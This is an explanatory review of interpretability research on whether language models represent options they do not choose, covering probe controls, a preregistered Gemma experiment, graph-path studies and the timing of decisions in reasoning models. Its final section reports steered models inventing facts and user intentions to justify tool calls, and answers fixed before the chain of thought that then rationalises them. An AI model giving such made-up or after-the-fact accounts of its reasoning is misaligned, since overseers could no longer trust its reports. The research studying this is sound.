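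Again, each test concerned a single target. "A bookkeeper" would also answer the prompt, and a model could represent both jobs and write the article that fits the more likely one. Some of Maar and colleagues' questions could test this, because they have two good answers, such as "an eye" and "a heart". They found that steering towards one noun changed both the answer and the article before it, but this doesn't show that the other noun was a candidate at the same time.

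The two studies seem to disagree about whether models choose the earlier words in a couplet's line to prepare for its rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen weakened the features for the original rhyme in Qwen3 and strengthened those for a new one. With this steering, the 14-billion-parameter model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% accuracy at ordinary rhyming. The other words in the line also changed. But when they removed the last word and kept steering, the model was as likely to supply the new rhyme after the original line as after the line it had written under steering. The new wording therefore didn't seem to prepare for the new rhyme, whereas Maar and colleagues found such preparation in every model they tested, including Qwen3.

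Part of the explanation may be that the tests measure different things. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which left only the wording of the second line to suggest a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and the steering, which both supply a rhyme directly and could mask a weak hint from the wording. The two results are compatible if the wording of Qwen's lines only slightly favours their rhymes.

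The mechanism that Hanna and Ameisen describe fits this reading. In the larger Qwen-3 models, features that mark the approaching end of a line become active partway through that line. They make the model attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyming sound from there. In a few couplets, the model also has a feature for a specific word shortly before writing it, such as "night" before "in the night". This looks like planning over a short phrase, not the whole line.

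### An unused path through a graph

In rhyme experiments, it is hard to tell which words the model could have represented. A puzzle with exactly two solutions avoids this problem. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to find paths through graphs. Each prompt listed the connections between numbered nodes in random order, and the model had to write a path from node 1 to node 2. In a simplified example, both "1 11 8 2" and "1 17 13 2" are correct.

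Every graph in this test contained two correct paths and an incorrect decoy path. The paths shared no nodes, so information about one could not reveal another. The researchers considered only puzzles that the model solved. They tested whether its hidden states before the first token of the answer contained information about the correct path that it did not go on to write.

Those hidden states contain too many numbers to compare directly. The researchers trained a second network to compress them into one of a limited number of codes, from which it could roughly reconstruct the original numbers. Another network did the same for whole paths. Each puzzle then had one code for the model's hidden states, one for the unused correct path and one for the decoy. This method is less likely than a probe to compute something that the model hasn't, because the compressing network is trained only to reconstruct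 its input, while a probe is trained to predict the answer.

The researchers then measured how closely the codes were related, using mutual information. For two codes $X$ and $Y$, it is

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)},$$

where $p(x,y)$ is the share of puzzles that have both code $x$ and code $y$. It measures how much one learns about $Y$ by seeing $X$.

Suppose there are only two codes for hidden states and two for unused paths, and the counts for 100 puzzles are as follows:

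| | Path code 1 | Path code 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State code 1 | 40 | 10 |
| State code 2 | 10 | 40 |

Each code occurs 50 times, so if the codes were unrelated, we would expect 25 puzzles in every cell. The mutual information is 0.8 × log₂(0.4/0.25) + 0.2 × log₂(0.1/0.25), or about 0.278 bits. It would be 1 bit if the codes always matched and 0 if they were unrelated. If the counts for the decoy were 30, 20, 20 and 30, its mutual information would be about 0.029 bits.

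The ratio of the two numbers is high, at 9.6, but someone who saw the state code could guess the unused path's code correctly 80% of the time and the decoy's code 60% of the time. A high ratio therefore shows that the hidden states are more closely related to the unused path than to the decoy, but not that they specify the unused path completely.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained one kind of model to predict the next token and another to predict several upcoming tokens at once. Both generated their answers one token at a time. The short paths had four nodes, including the start and the goal, and the long ones had six.

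| Training | Short paths: ratio | Short paths: accuracy | Long paths: ratio | Long paths: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1, so the models had more information about the unused correct path than about the decoy. The training method made no consistent difference. At both lengths, the kind of model that solved more puzzles also had the higher ratio, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that better solvers keep more information about alternatives. This pattern is tentative because it rests on only two comparisons.

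The decoy rules out some simple explanations. The prompt lists every connection in the graph, so a hidden state that merely stored the prompt might contain information about all the paths, but there would be no obvious reason for it to favour the correct one. Someone who knew only the path the model chose also couldn't easily work out the unused one by elimination, because the decoy would remain too.

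But the correct path may still stand out because the goal is always node 2. A model could note which nodes connect directly to 2 without tracing a route from the start. This shortcut would identify one of the two middle nodes on a short path but only one of the four on a long path, which fits the lower ratios for long paths. A decoy that connected to the goal but not to the start would help distinguish this shortcut from knowledge of a whole path.

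Another result from Ustaomeroglu and colleagues fits both explanations. On short paths, the model's hidden states before the answer were more closely related to its state when writing the second middle node than to its state when writing the first. They compare this to a person working backward from the goal. In an artificial grammar task, where the next few tokens matter most, the same kind of relation dropped to about a fifth of its initial strength after ten tokens. So how far ahead a model's hidden states stay related to its later ones seems to depend on what the task requires.

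The study also doesn't test by intervention whether information about the unused path affects the choice. If erasing that information made the model more confident in the path it was going to write, that would be evidence that the paths compete. If nothing changed, the model would resemble the idle-map program, which ignores the routes it traces. The results are therefore decent evidence that the models represent something about an alternative, but little evidence that they compare the options or that their choice depends on the alternative.

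### Unspoken words in Claude

The small transformers only solved graphs. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Gurnee and colleagues, studied Anthropic's much larger Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5, on more varied tasks. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the work with a comparison to the small part of brain activity that people can describe and use for deliberate reasoning.

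The main tool is the Jacobian lens, which turns a hidden state into a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to say, now or later. The researchers measured how a small change in the hidden state at one layer shifts the final hidden state at the same and later tokens, and averaged this over 1,000 texts. The result is a table of numbers $J$ for each layer. For a hidden state $h$, the lens gives each word a score using

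$$\text{softmax}(W\,\text{norm}(J h)),$$

where $\text{norm}$ rescales the numbers and $W$ is the model's own last step, which turns a final hidden state into scores for words. Without $J$, this is the logit lens that Sandmann and colleagues used on the chess network.

The lens shows several unspoken candidates at once. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to silently count the characters in each line of a text, the reading after a line of 40 characters included "forty", 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". When they asked it to think about citrus fruits while it copied an unrelated sentence, "orange" ranked first at many layers and "lemon" sometimes appeared.

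A list of nearby numbers might only reflect how the lens works. Suppose the directions for "forty" and "41" have an overlap of 0.8, where identical directions have an overlap of 1. A hidden state that contained only "forty" would then score 1 for "forty" and 0.8 for "41", so both would appear near the top. Gurnee and colleagues have a stricter method, in which they look for a small set of words that together account for the hidden state. With this method, they find that about 25 words are meaningfully active at a time.

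Those 25 words needn't be alternatives to one another. For example, while the model counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which describe its progress. Even if the model holds 39, 40 and 41 as separate guesses about the length of a line, they are possible answers to a factual question, not yet actions it could take. They would become candidates for what to write if someone asked for the number.

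In an experiment that comes closer to a choice, researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer", which is what the model said. When they swapped the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" direction, the model said "Rugby" instead. Across many categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

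So what the lens reads helps determine the answer. But the researchers deliberately chose the inserted items from outside the model's ten most likely answers. As with the edits to the Sokoban network's plan, changing the answer this way doesn't show that the model was already considering the inserted item. One could test for that by weakening "Soccer" without adding anything and seeing whether the runner-up in the lens becomes the answer.

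### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

When a model writes out its reasoning, it has to pick one token at each step, even if its hidden state contains information about several. Coconut, a training method from 2024, has the model feed its last hidden state directly into the next step instead of choosing a token and reading it back in. The model can do this several times before it writes anything.

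*Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) describes mathematically how one such vector could hold several branches of a graph search. Suppose node 11 is represented by (1, 0, 0), node 17 by (0, 1, 0) and node 23 by (0, 0, 1). After one step from the start, the vector (0.5, 0.5, 0) can represent both 11 and 17. If the next step replaces every node with its neighbours, it extends both paths at once. A model that had to write a token would have to choose 11 or 17 first, and try the other later if it chose badly.

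This would be a direct way to hold several options, but a model that follows a single path might also produce (0.5, 0.5, 0) if it is uncertain whether that path goes through 11 or 17. Later vectors help distinguish the two cases. If the model is searching, the next vector should include the neighbours of both nodes, and a branch that reaches a dead end should fade while the other continues.

An intervention could then test whether the model uses both branches. If only the path through 17 reaches the goal, removing 17 from the vector should make the model fail, but removing 11 should not. If both paths reach the goal, removing either one should make the model more likely to take the other. A mathematical construction shows only that a network can search this way, so a test like this is needed to find out whether a particular trained model does. The result might not hold for ordinary language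 models.

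## How to test for the option not taken

Suppose a probe can read "well" from a network's hidden state just before the network outputs A at the junction. One explanation is that the network worked out where route B leads, but there are less interesting ones:

- The prompt contains the sentence "B leads to the well", and the hidden state holds a copy of it.
- The hidden state contains only the chosen destination, the orchard. If the well is the only other place on the map, the probe can name it by elimination.
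- The hidden state preserves the rules of the map, and the probe has learned to solve the puzzle from them.

Even if the network computes where B leads, it may not use the result, just as the idle-map program doesn't use its map. Researchers have developed controls for these problems, mostly in studies of grammar, and a test for an unchosen option must combine several of them.

### Clues in the prompt

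A network calculates its hidden states from its input, so they can't hold more information about any property than the input does. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) add that, under a mild assumption, the hidden states for a whole sentence taken together hold exactly as much. When a prompt describes a map, the hidden states therefore almost certainly contain enough information to reconstruct route B, whether or not the network ever traced it. To find out whether the network has done some of that reconstruction itself, researchers compare the probe with simpler methods that use the same prompt.

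The simplest comparison for a probe is a classifier that sees only the text. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) makes this comparison for probes that detect unsafe requests, using AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random unsafe request above a random safe one. The probes reached 0.878 to 0.931, and the best text classifier reached 0.728. On an independent set of requests, the probes' advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, depending on the model.

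Another comparison uses a different model's hidden states. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a probe predicted how a 70-billion-parameter model would respond to a prompt, with a balanced accuracy of 0.866. The same kind of probe scored 0.72 on a 1-billion-parameter model that never produced those responses. Most of the probe's accuracy above the guessing rate of 0.5 therefore came from information available to any model that could process the prompt. Part of the remaining gap may also come from the larger model encoding the prompt in more detail.

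### What the probe learns by itself

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a way to measure how much a probe can learn without relying on the property it is meant to detect. Their main example is labelling words with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "ran" might always get label 12. The labels follow no rule of grammar, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

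They call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes do equally well on the real task, but the small neural network is nearly as good at learning nonsense labels. Its high score on the real task is therefore much weaker evidence about the hidden state. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a probe with low selectivity may have exploited irrelevant features.

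A control task has to match the shortcut that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to hidden states from a chain of thought. Its probes predict whether patching in one of these states will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the chain, so a probe could do well using position alone. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. The real probes' AUC is on average 0.26 to 0.28 higher than that of the shuffled control, so they must be using something besides position.

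Pimentel and colleagues reject the premise behind control tasks, arguing that a probe learning a task is no different from a representation containing the answer. They conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a more practical problem with control tasks. Its method scored 74.48% on labels assigned to words at random, even though other tests suggested that it was unlikely to learn the task by itself. The hidden state contains the word's identity, so a high score on the control task may partly reflect the hidden state as well as the probe's own learning.

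Pimentel and colleagues are right if the aim is to measure how much information a hidden state contains. But to test for unchosen options, we need to know whether the network traced route B, and a powerful enough probe could trace it from a copy of the map in the hidden state even if the network never had. A simple probe is less likely to do this, but more likely to miss information that the network stores in a complicated form.

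### Present but unused

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. With random word vectors, accuracy for the same network design fell to about 61%, where guessing gives 50%.

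To test whether a network uses some information, one can remove it and see whether the output changes. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) did this with BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context. A probe could detect with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, but removing this information from the last layer changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words only from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing information about broad parts of speech lowered that accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%.

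Any damage to a hidden state can lower a network's accuracy, so Elazar and colleagues added two controls. They removed an equal number of random directions, which lowered accuracy only to 89.7% for parts of speech. They also gave the removed labels back to the network and retrained its last step. Accuracy recovered, which suggests that the missing labels could account for the earlier drop.

The result depends on how cleanly one removes the information. Elazar and colleagues repeatedly trained a linear probe and deleted the directions it used, which can remove hundreds of directions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for grammatical relations between words. BERT's accuracy fell to 8.7% after 779 directions were deleted, but it fell to 4.7% when the 779 directions were chosen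 at random, so the drop can't be attributed to the loss of grammatical information.

A more precise method, mean projection, uses the average hidden state for each label. Suppose the average is (2, 7) when route B leads to a barn and (4, 7) when it leads to a well. The averages differ only in the first number, so the method removes that number's variation and leaves the second alone. For grammatical relations, it removed only 41 directions, and accuracy fell to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% after removing 41 random directions. This gap is much better evidence that BERT uses information about grammatical relations.

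If removing information from a network leaves its output unchanged, the network may still use that information. It may keep another copy at a different token, or have used the information in an earlier layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest use in an earlier layer as a possible explanation for their result on phrases.

### A preregistered test on Gemma

Sion's experiments with Gemma-4-31B-it, reported in a single-author preprint from November 2026, show how these problems arise in a search for an unchosen route. In the main test, each graph had two branches with three arbitrarily labeled states between the opening action and the reward, and Gemma had to choose the branch with the better reward.

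Sion's first target for the probe was the final state on the unchosen branch. Before recording any hidden states, Sion found that in all 300 pilot graphs this state had the smallest reward in the prompt. A probe could therefore have identified it from the smallest number, without following a route. Sion replaced this target with the second state on that branch, which is further from the printed rewards.

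Gemma also had to be able to do the task. Sion had dropped an earlier candidate, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, because it chose correctly in only 9 of 16 two-step graphs. Gemma chose correctly in all 60 two-step graphs and 48 of 60 four-step graphs.

The probe chose among the labels of all six intermediate states. It gave candidate $c$ the score

$$s(c)=z^{\top}UV^{\top}e(c),$$

where $z$ is Gemma's hidden state just before it answers and $e(c)$ is a list of numbers for the candidate's label, called its key. The learned tables $U$ and $V$ reduce both lists to eight numbers, and the probe multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. It picks the candidate with the highest score.

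Sion tested the probe on pairs of graphs that had the same best action but differed on the unchosen branch. A pair counted as correct only if the probe identified the right state in both graphs. Independent random guesses among six candidates would get 1/36 of pairs right, or about 0.028.

Sion preregistered the test, fixing the method and the criterion for success in advance. The probe had to beat four simpler methods on a sealed set of new graphs. The set contained 293 usable pairs, in which Gemma had chosen correctly both times. The probe scored 0.020, the same as a version trained on shuffled targets. A method that used only seven features of the text and Gemma's chosen letter scored 0.195, although it didn't trace routes through the graph.

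The preregistered test clearly failed. Either Gemma or the probe could have been the cause, and further checks pointed to the probe. It couldn't reliably identify even the first state on the *chosen* branch, even though the prompt gives that state directly. The probe's keys came from Gemma's context-free vectors for the tokens in each label, and Gemma's hidden state apparently didn't relate to those vectors in a way the probe could use. The score of 0.020 is therefore very weak evidence about what Gemma represented.

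### Finding the answer by elimination

Sion then replaced the keys with Gemma's hidden states from where each label appears in the prompt as a destination. The new probe worked much better. In exploratory tests on the development data, it correctly identified the second state on the unchosen branch in both graphs for 68.8% of pairs.

A flaw in the task weakens this evidence that Gemma represents the unchosen route. Each graph has exactly two states at the second step, one on each branch. If these are Q7 and M2, and Q7 is on the chosen branch, M2 must be on the other. A control that first found the chosen state and then named the other one was correct for 81.8% of pairs.

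This doesn't prove that the probe used elimination, but its score can't show that it did anything else. More graphs wouldn't help, because the same shortcut would work in all of them. Sion had prepared a new sealed test for this probe but decided not to run it. The decoy paths in the graph study by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues partly avoided this problem.

With the new keys, a control that used only the keys and the chosen letter could identify the first state on the chosen branch with perfect accuracy in some settings. Gemma's hidden state at a label already contains information about where that label belongs in the graph, so a probe can get the right answer from the keys even if the hidden state just before the answer adds nothing.

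### Swapping the unchosen continuation

The redesigned task has a fork on each branch. Suppose route B leads from the junction to a gate, where one path crosses a bridge and another crosses a ford. In world 1, the bridge leads to the well and the ford to a dead end. In world 2, the reverse is true. In both worlds, route A still leads to the orchard and is the better choice, and the probe has to identify whether the bridge or the ford leads to the well.

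Naming the chosen route no longer helps, because both candidates are on the unchosen route. Sion put the lines that change between the worlds after the places where the prompt introduces the bridge and the ford, so that the keys couldn't reveal the answer. Gemma's hidden state at a token depends only on that token and earlier ones, so each key should be the same in both worlds. Sion checked 1,000 pairs and found that the keys were bit-for-bit identical.

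A decoder that sees only the chosen letter, the two labels and their keys can't score above 0.5 on such pairs. Call these inputs $x$, and let $g$ be the rule that the decoder uses to turn them into an answer:

1. The inputs are the same in both worlds, so $g(x)$ gives the same answer in both.
2. The correct answer is "bridge" in world 1 and "ford" in world 2.
3. The decoder can therefore be right in at most one of the two worlds, which gives an accuracy of at most 0.5 on the pair.
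4. The same is true of every pair, so its average accuracy is also at most 0.5.

Guessing at random doesn't help. If the decoder answers "bridge" with probability $q$ and "ford" otherwise, its expected accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2}q+\frac{1}{2}(1-q)=\frac{1}{2}.$$

This assumes that the random guess contains no information about which world the decoder is in.

A probe that reliably scores above 0.5 must therefore get some information from the lines that changed. In Sion's design, it can get that information only from Gemma's hidden state just before the answer. But the proof does not rule out that this state contains a trace of the changed lines without Gemma having followed the branch, or that Gemma worked backward from the reward.

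The text can also contain shortcuts that the proof doesn't cover. In early versions of the task, counting how often each label appeared revealed which path continued. Sion lengthened the dead ends to remove this clue.

### The right chance level for pairs

Sion originally planned to assume that a guessing probe would get both worlds right 25% of the time. With two possible answers per world, this figure (0.5 × 0.5) assumes that the guess in one world is independent of the guess in the other.

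Suppose a probe always gives opposite answers in the two worlds but assigns them at random. It answers either "bridge, ford", which is right both times, or "ford, bridge", which is wrong both times. In 100 pairs, it will get both worlds right about 50 times, twice the supposed chance level of 25. A real probe might behave like this because the prompts differ, and it could respond to the difference without having learned which answer goes with which prompt.

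| How the probe guesses | Both worlds right | Accuracy per world |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer in both worlds | 0% | 50% |
| Independent answers | 25% | 50% |
| Opposite answers | 50% | 50% |

Sion simulated a probe that gave opposite answers and had no information about the target. With 0.25 as the chance level, the planned test came out positive every time. Before recording data for the new task, Sion switched to accuracy per world, which is 0.5 for all three kinds of guessing.

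The average is then right, but the two worlds in a pair are still not independent. If a probe gives opposite answers for them, each pair contributes either two successes or none. Its accuracy over 100 pairs then varies by about 0.05 around 0.5, whereas the accuracy of 200 independent guesses would vary by about 0.035. A test that ignores this will report too many false positives.

Sion therefore grouped the worlds into families that share a graph and calculated how far each family's average accuracy was from 0.5. If a probe's accuracy is at chance, a deviation of +0.1 is as likely as one of −0.1. The test randomly flips the signs of the deviations many times and counts how often the overall average is at least as high as the real one. With three families, all at +0.1, one of the eight possible sign patterns gives an average that high, so $p$ would be 1/8. In simulations, the corrected test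 gave false positives 2.2% to 2.5% of the time, close to the intended 2.5%.

### What the null result shows

On its first run, the new probe identified the path that continued on the unchosen branch with an accuracy of 0.479, no better than guessing. But it also failed a positive control, a test that a working probe should pass. The control was to identify the first state on the chosen branch from twelve candidates. The probe scored 0.399, below the minimum of 0.80 that Sion had set, so Sion treated the result as inconclusive.

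With more training data and a better layer, the probe scored 0.886 on this control. It also identified which path continued on the chosen branch with an accuracy of 0.756. But its accuracy for the unchosen branch was 0.521 across 141 families (p = 0.18), so it found no clear sign of that branch.

This is some evidence against a strong, easily readable signal about the unchosen continuation at that point in Gemma's computation, but it isn't evidence that Gemma never represented that continuation. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) quotes earlier studies that took low accuracy to mean that a representation lacks a property. Low accuracy supports the narrower conclusion, described in *Excess Separability* (2026), that a linear probe can't read the property at the chosen place.

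The choice of property to probe for can make a large difference, as it did for a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports that linear probes read the board poorly from the network's hidden states, while non-linear probes did well. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then found that the linear probes had been trained to detect the wrong property. Linear probes for black, white and empty squares reached at most about 75% accuracy, but linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.5%.

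A model might encode a disc as 1 if it belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. When Black is about to move, 1 means a black disc, but one turn later it means a white one. A linear probe trained to detect black discs over the whole game would find no consistent relationship, even though the number always distinguishes the current player's discs from the opponent's.

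Something similar could have happened with Gemma. The unchosen branch can be either A or B, depending on Gemma's choice. If Gemma stores what lies on each route by letter, a simple probe that looks for the unchosen continuation in both cases could miss it. The positive controls don't rule this out because they concern the chosen branch, which Gemma might store separately for use in its answer.

Sion's probe read one layer at the last token of the prompt, but the information could also be elsewhere. Language models can store information at an earlier token and retrieve it later, as Qwen and Llama seem to do with rhymes. When Sion moved the changed lines so that Gemma read them before the labels, the keys could differ between worlds, and accuracy for the unchosen branch rose to 0.703. In a later exploratory check, controls without Gemma's hidden state from before the answer scored at most 0.517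 on these pairs. So that state and the keys together contained information about the unchosen path, although this doesn't show that Gemma compared the path with anything.

Sample size matters too. If the true accuracy were 0.52, a new sealed test with 600 families would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting the difference from 0.5. Sion decided not to run one, so the results from the redesigned task remain exploratory.

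Another possibility is that Gemma didn't represent the unchosen continuation, because the task may not require it. A model could start from the largest reward in the prompt, trace it back to route A and answer "A" without following route B. A better task would spread small rewards along each route, so that no single number identifies the better one. The model would then have to add up the rewards on both routes, and a null result would be more surprising.

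### A test in five steps

These lessons suggest running the test in the following order. Each step supports only a limited conclusion, and a researcher should set the criteria for every step before looking at the results for the unchosen branch.

1. **Check competence.** The model should choose correctly in new graphs far more often than chance, including when the letters and labels change. Passing shows that the model can use the rules well enough for a null result to be worth interpreting. It doesn't show that the model considers alternatives, since it might use a shortcut.

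2. **Swap the unchosen continuation.** The researcher changes what follows from B while the model goes on choosing A, and trains a probe to tell the two versions apart. This is the reverse of a revaluation test, in which the choice is supposed to change. An accuracy reliably above 0.5 shows that the hidden state responds to the unchosen branch. It doesn't show that the model traced that branch or used it.

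3. **Run the elimination and text controls.** These include finding the chosen state and naming the other one, using only the keys and the chosen letter, using only features of the text, and applying the same probe to a much smaller model. If the real probe beats all of them, these particular shortcuts don't explain its success. The researcher can then say that the model represents something about the unchosen continuation, though not how it arrived at it.

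4. **Run a positive control.** The same probe should be able to read something similar that the model must represent, with the same amount of data. The best control would be a task in which the model has to report where B leads before it chooses. If the probe passes this control and still finds nothing on the unchosen branch, the researcher can conclude that this probe would probably have detected a signal of similar strength and form at that place. If the probe fails the control, a null result permits no conclusion about the model.

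5. **Change one option's represented consequences.** At the junction, the researcher edits the hidden state so that it represents a reward of 8 at the well instead of 3, leaves the prompt alone and predicts the new action. Nanda and colleagues did something comparable with the Othello network. They edited its hidden state as if a disc had changed colour and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors was 0.10, compared with 2.72 without the edit.

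An edit at the junction could also push the model towards the letter B without affecting what it represents about the well. To avoid this, the researcher can construct the edit from prompts in which A is worth 9. The model should then answer A whether B is worth 3 or 8, so the difference between its hidden states shouldn't include a change of answer. The researcher then applies this difference to new prompts and checks a set of predictions:

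| Reward for A | Represented reward for B, before and after the edit | Predicted action |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 → 4 | A |
| 5 | 3 → 8 | B |
| 9 | 3 → 8 | A |

An edit that only favours the letter B would tend to produce B in the last row too. Random edits of the same size should not produce the predicted pattern either. If the predictions hold, the researcher can conclude that the action depends on how the represented consequences of B compare with those of A.

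The earlier steps are still necessary because an edit can add information that the model didn't have, which may have happened when researchers steered the Sokoban network onto a longer route. If the predictions fail, the model may not use what it represents about B, or the edit may have missed the copy that the model uses.

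## When a reasoning language model commits to an action

In Sion's experiments, Gemma answered with one letter immediately after reading the prompt. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought first, so it could settle on an action at many more points. At the junction, it might write: "Route A leads to the orchard, worth 5. Route B leads to the well, worth 3. A is better, so I'll take A."

This text lists both options, attaches consequences to them and compares them. But if the model was going to output A whatever it wrote about the well, route B was no longer an open option by the time the text mentioned it. The word "decided" can cover three different situations here:

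- The decision is predictable, which means that a probe can tell from the hidden state which action will follow. This can be true before the model has compared anything, since a hidden state that merely stores the rewards 5 and 3 is enough to predict A.
- The model has a leaning. Its hidden state already favours A in a way that affects the action, but information about B could still change the outcome.
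- The model has committed, so information about B no longer changes the action.

### Reading the decision before the reasoning

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied models' decisions about whether to call tools, which are programs that can, for example, look up the weather. The model gets a request and a list of tools, reasons in writing, and then either calls a tool or replies in text. The researchers recorded the hidden states of two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, just before the first word of reasoning. They trained linear probes on these states to predict whether the model would call a tool.

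On two benchmarks, the best probes had an AUC above 0.90 for both models (guessing gives 0.5) and above 0.95 in three of the four model-benchmark pairs. The probes' AUC was lower 5% to 10% of the way through the reasoning, then recovered to nearly 1 by the end. Their predictions of the decision before the reasoning matched their predictions at the end more than 80% of the time.

Many of these decisions are easy to predict from the request. If a user asks for a song and the only tool sets the volume, the model should not call it. A classifier given only the text might also do well, so a high AUC doesn't show that the model had already made the decision.

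Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, ran a similar test on yes-or-no questions. They used five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and read the hidden state at the colon in "Let's think step by step:". The results for Gemma 2 9B show how predictability varied with the task:

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC before reasoning |
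|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Plausible sports sentences | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The answer was most predictable on tasks where reasoning made little difference to accuracy. On logical deduction, where reasoning helped most, the AUC was only 0.69 to 0.88 across the five models. This makes sense, since a model that needs the written steps to work out an answer can't settle on one in advance.

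Cox and colleagues also altered the reasoning in samples of 50 correct responses. When they replaced the chain of thought with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they replaced it with reasoning that contained a mistake and implied the opposite answer, more than half of the answers about anachronisms changed in every model. Probes had predicted those answers before the reasoning with an AUC of at least 0.988, so an answer can be almost fully predictable before the model has committed to it.

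### Pushing the model towards the other action

To test whether the early signal affects behaviour, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered the models much as Maar and colleagues steered rhymes. The difference between the average hidden states before tool calls and before other replies gave them a direction, and they pushed the hidden state at one layer along it to encourage tool calls or against it to discourage them. Their abstract says that this changed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. With the strongest push and reasoning switched on, the rates were:

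| Model | Benchmark | Pushed away from a tool call | Pushed towards a tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Each figure comes from 100 examples. Pushes of similar size along an unrelated direction, taken from true-or-false questions, changed no decisions, so the effect is specific to tool calls.

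The experiment is weaker evidence about when the model decides. The researchers calculated the direction from hidden states before the reasoning, but they applied the push while the model read the prompt and at every token it wrote, so the push could have changed the decision at any point. Qwen3-4B was also easier to push when it reasoned than when it answered directly (62% against 29% for tool calls on When2Call). One explanation is that the push is applied more times during a long chain of thought.

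When a push changed the decision, the chain of thought often contained made-up reasons for the new action. In one example, a user says "play baby Shark" and the only tool sets the volume. Without the push, Qwen3-4B explains that it can't play music, but with the push it writes that the user may want the song, treats the volume control as a play button, and sets the volume to 100. Two language models judged such changes. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, they agreed on how to classify 58 cases in which the push produced a tool call. In 53 of these, the model had invented facts, default values or user intentions. In the other five, it had acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it.

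Esakkiraja and colleagues call this rationalisation. But the invented reasons come before the tool call in the text, so the push may have caused the call partly by changing the text. Researchers could test this by giving the altered chain of thought to the same model without the push. If the model still called the tool, the altered text would be enough to change its decision.

Cox and colleagues found a pattern that is harder to explain this way. Some of the models they pushed stated only true premises and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them, so the push seems to have affected the answer without going through the stated argument. In other cases, the models invented a premise, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

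Cox and colleagues compared pushes along the probe's direction with equally large pushes in random directions. Strong random pushes changed up to about half of the answers, as one would expect if the model were guessing. Pushes along the probe's direction changed more answers in every case. But when the researchers repeated the experiment with a reasoning model, neither kind of push changed the answer often, so the result may not carry over from instruction-tuned models to reasoning models.

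### An intervention that would find the commitment

Pushing a model towards B overrides its preference without telling it anything new about B. To find the point of commitment, one has to leave the preference alone and change what the model represents about the option:

1. Let the model reason normally up to a chosen sentence.
2. At that point only, edit the hidden state so that it represents a reward of 8 at the well instead of 3.
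3. Let the model finish without further edits and record its action.
4. Repeat this at later and later sentences until the edit stops changing the action.

Combined with a push along the direction that the probe uses, this would separate the three situations:

| Situation before the edit | Push towards B | B's reward edited from 3 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| A is predictable, but there is no leaning | No change | Changes to B |
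| The model leans towards A | Can change to B | Changes to B |
| The model has committed to A | Can change to B | No change |

Steering alone can't distinguish the last two rows, because strong enough steering might overturn even a commitment. "No change" in the last row is informative only if the same edit changed the action when applied earlier in the reasoning. Otherwise, the edit may have missed the information that the model uses.

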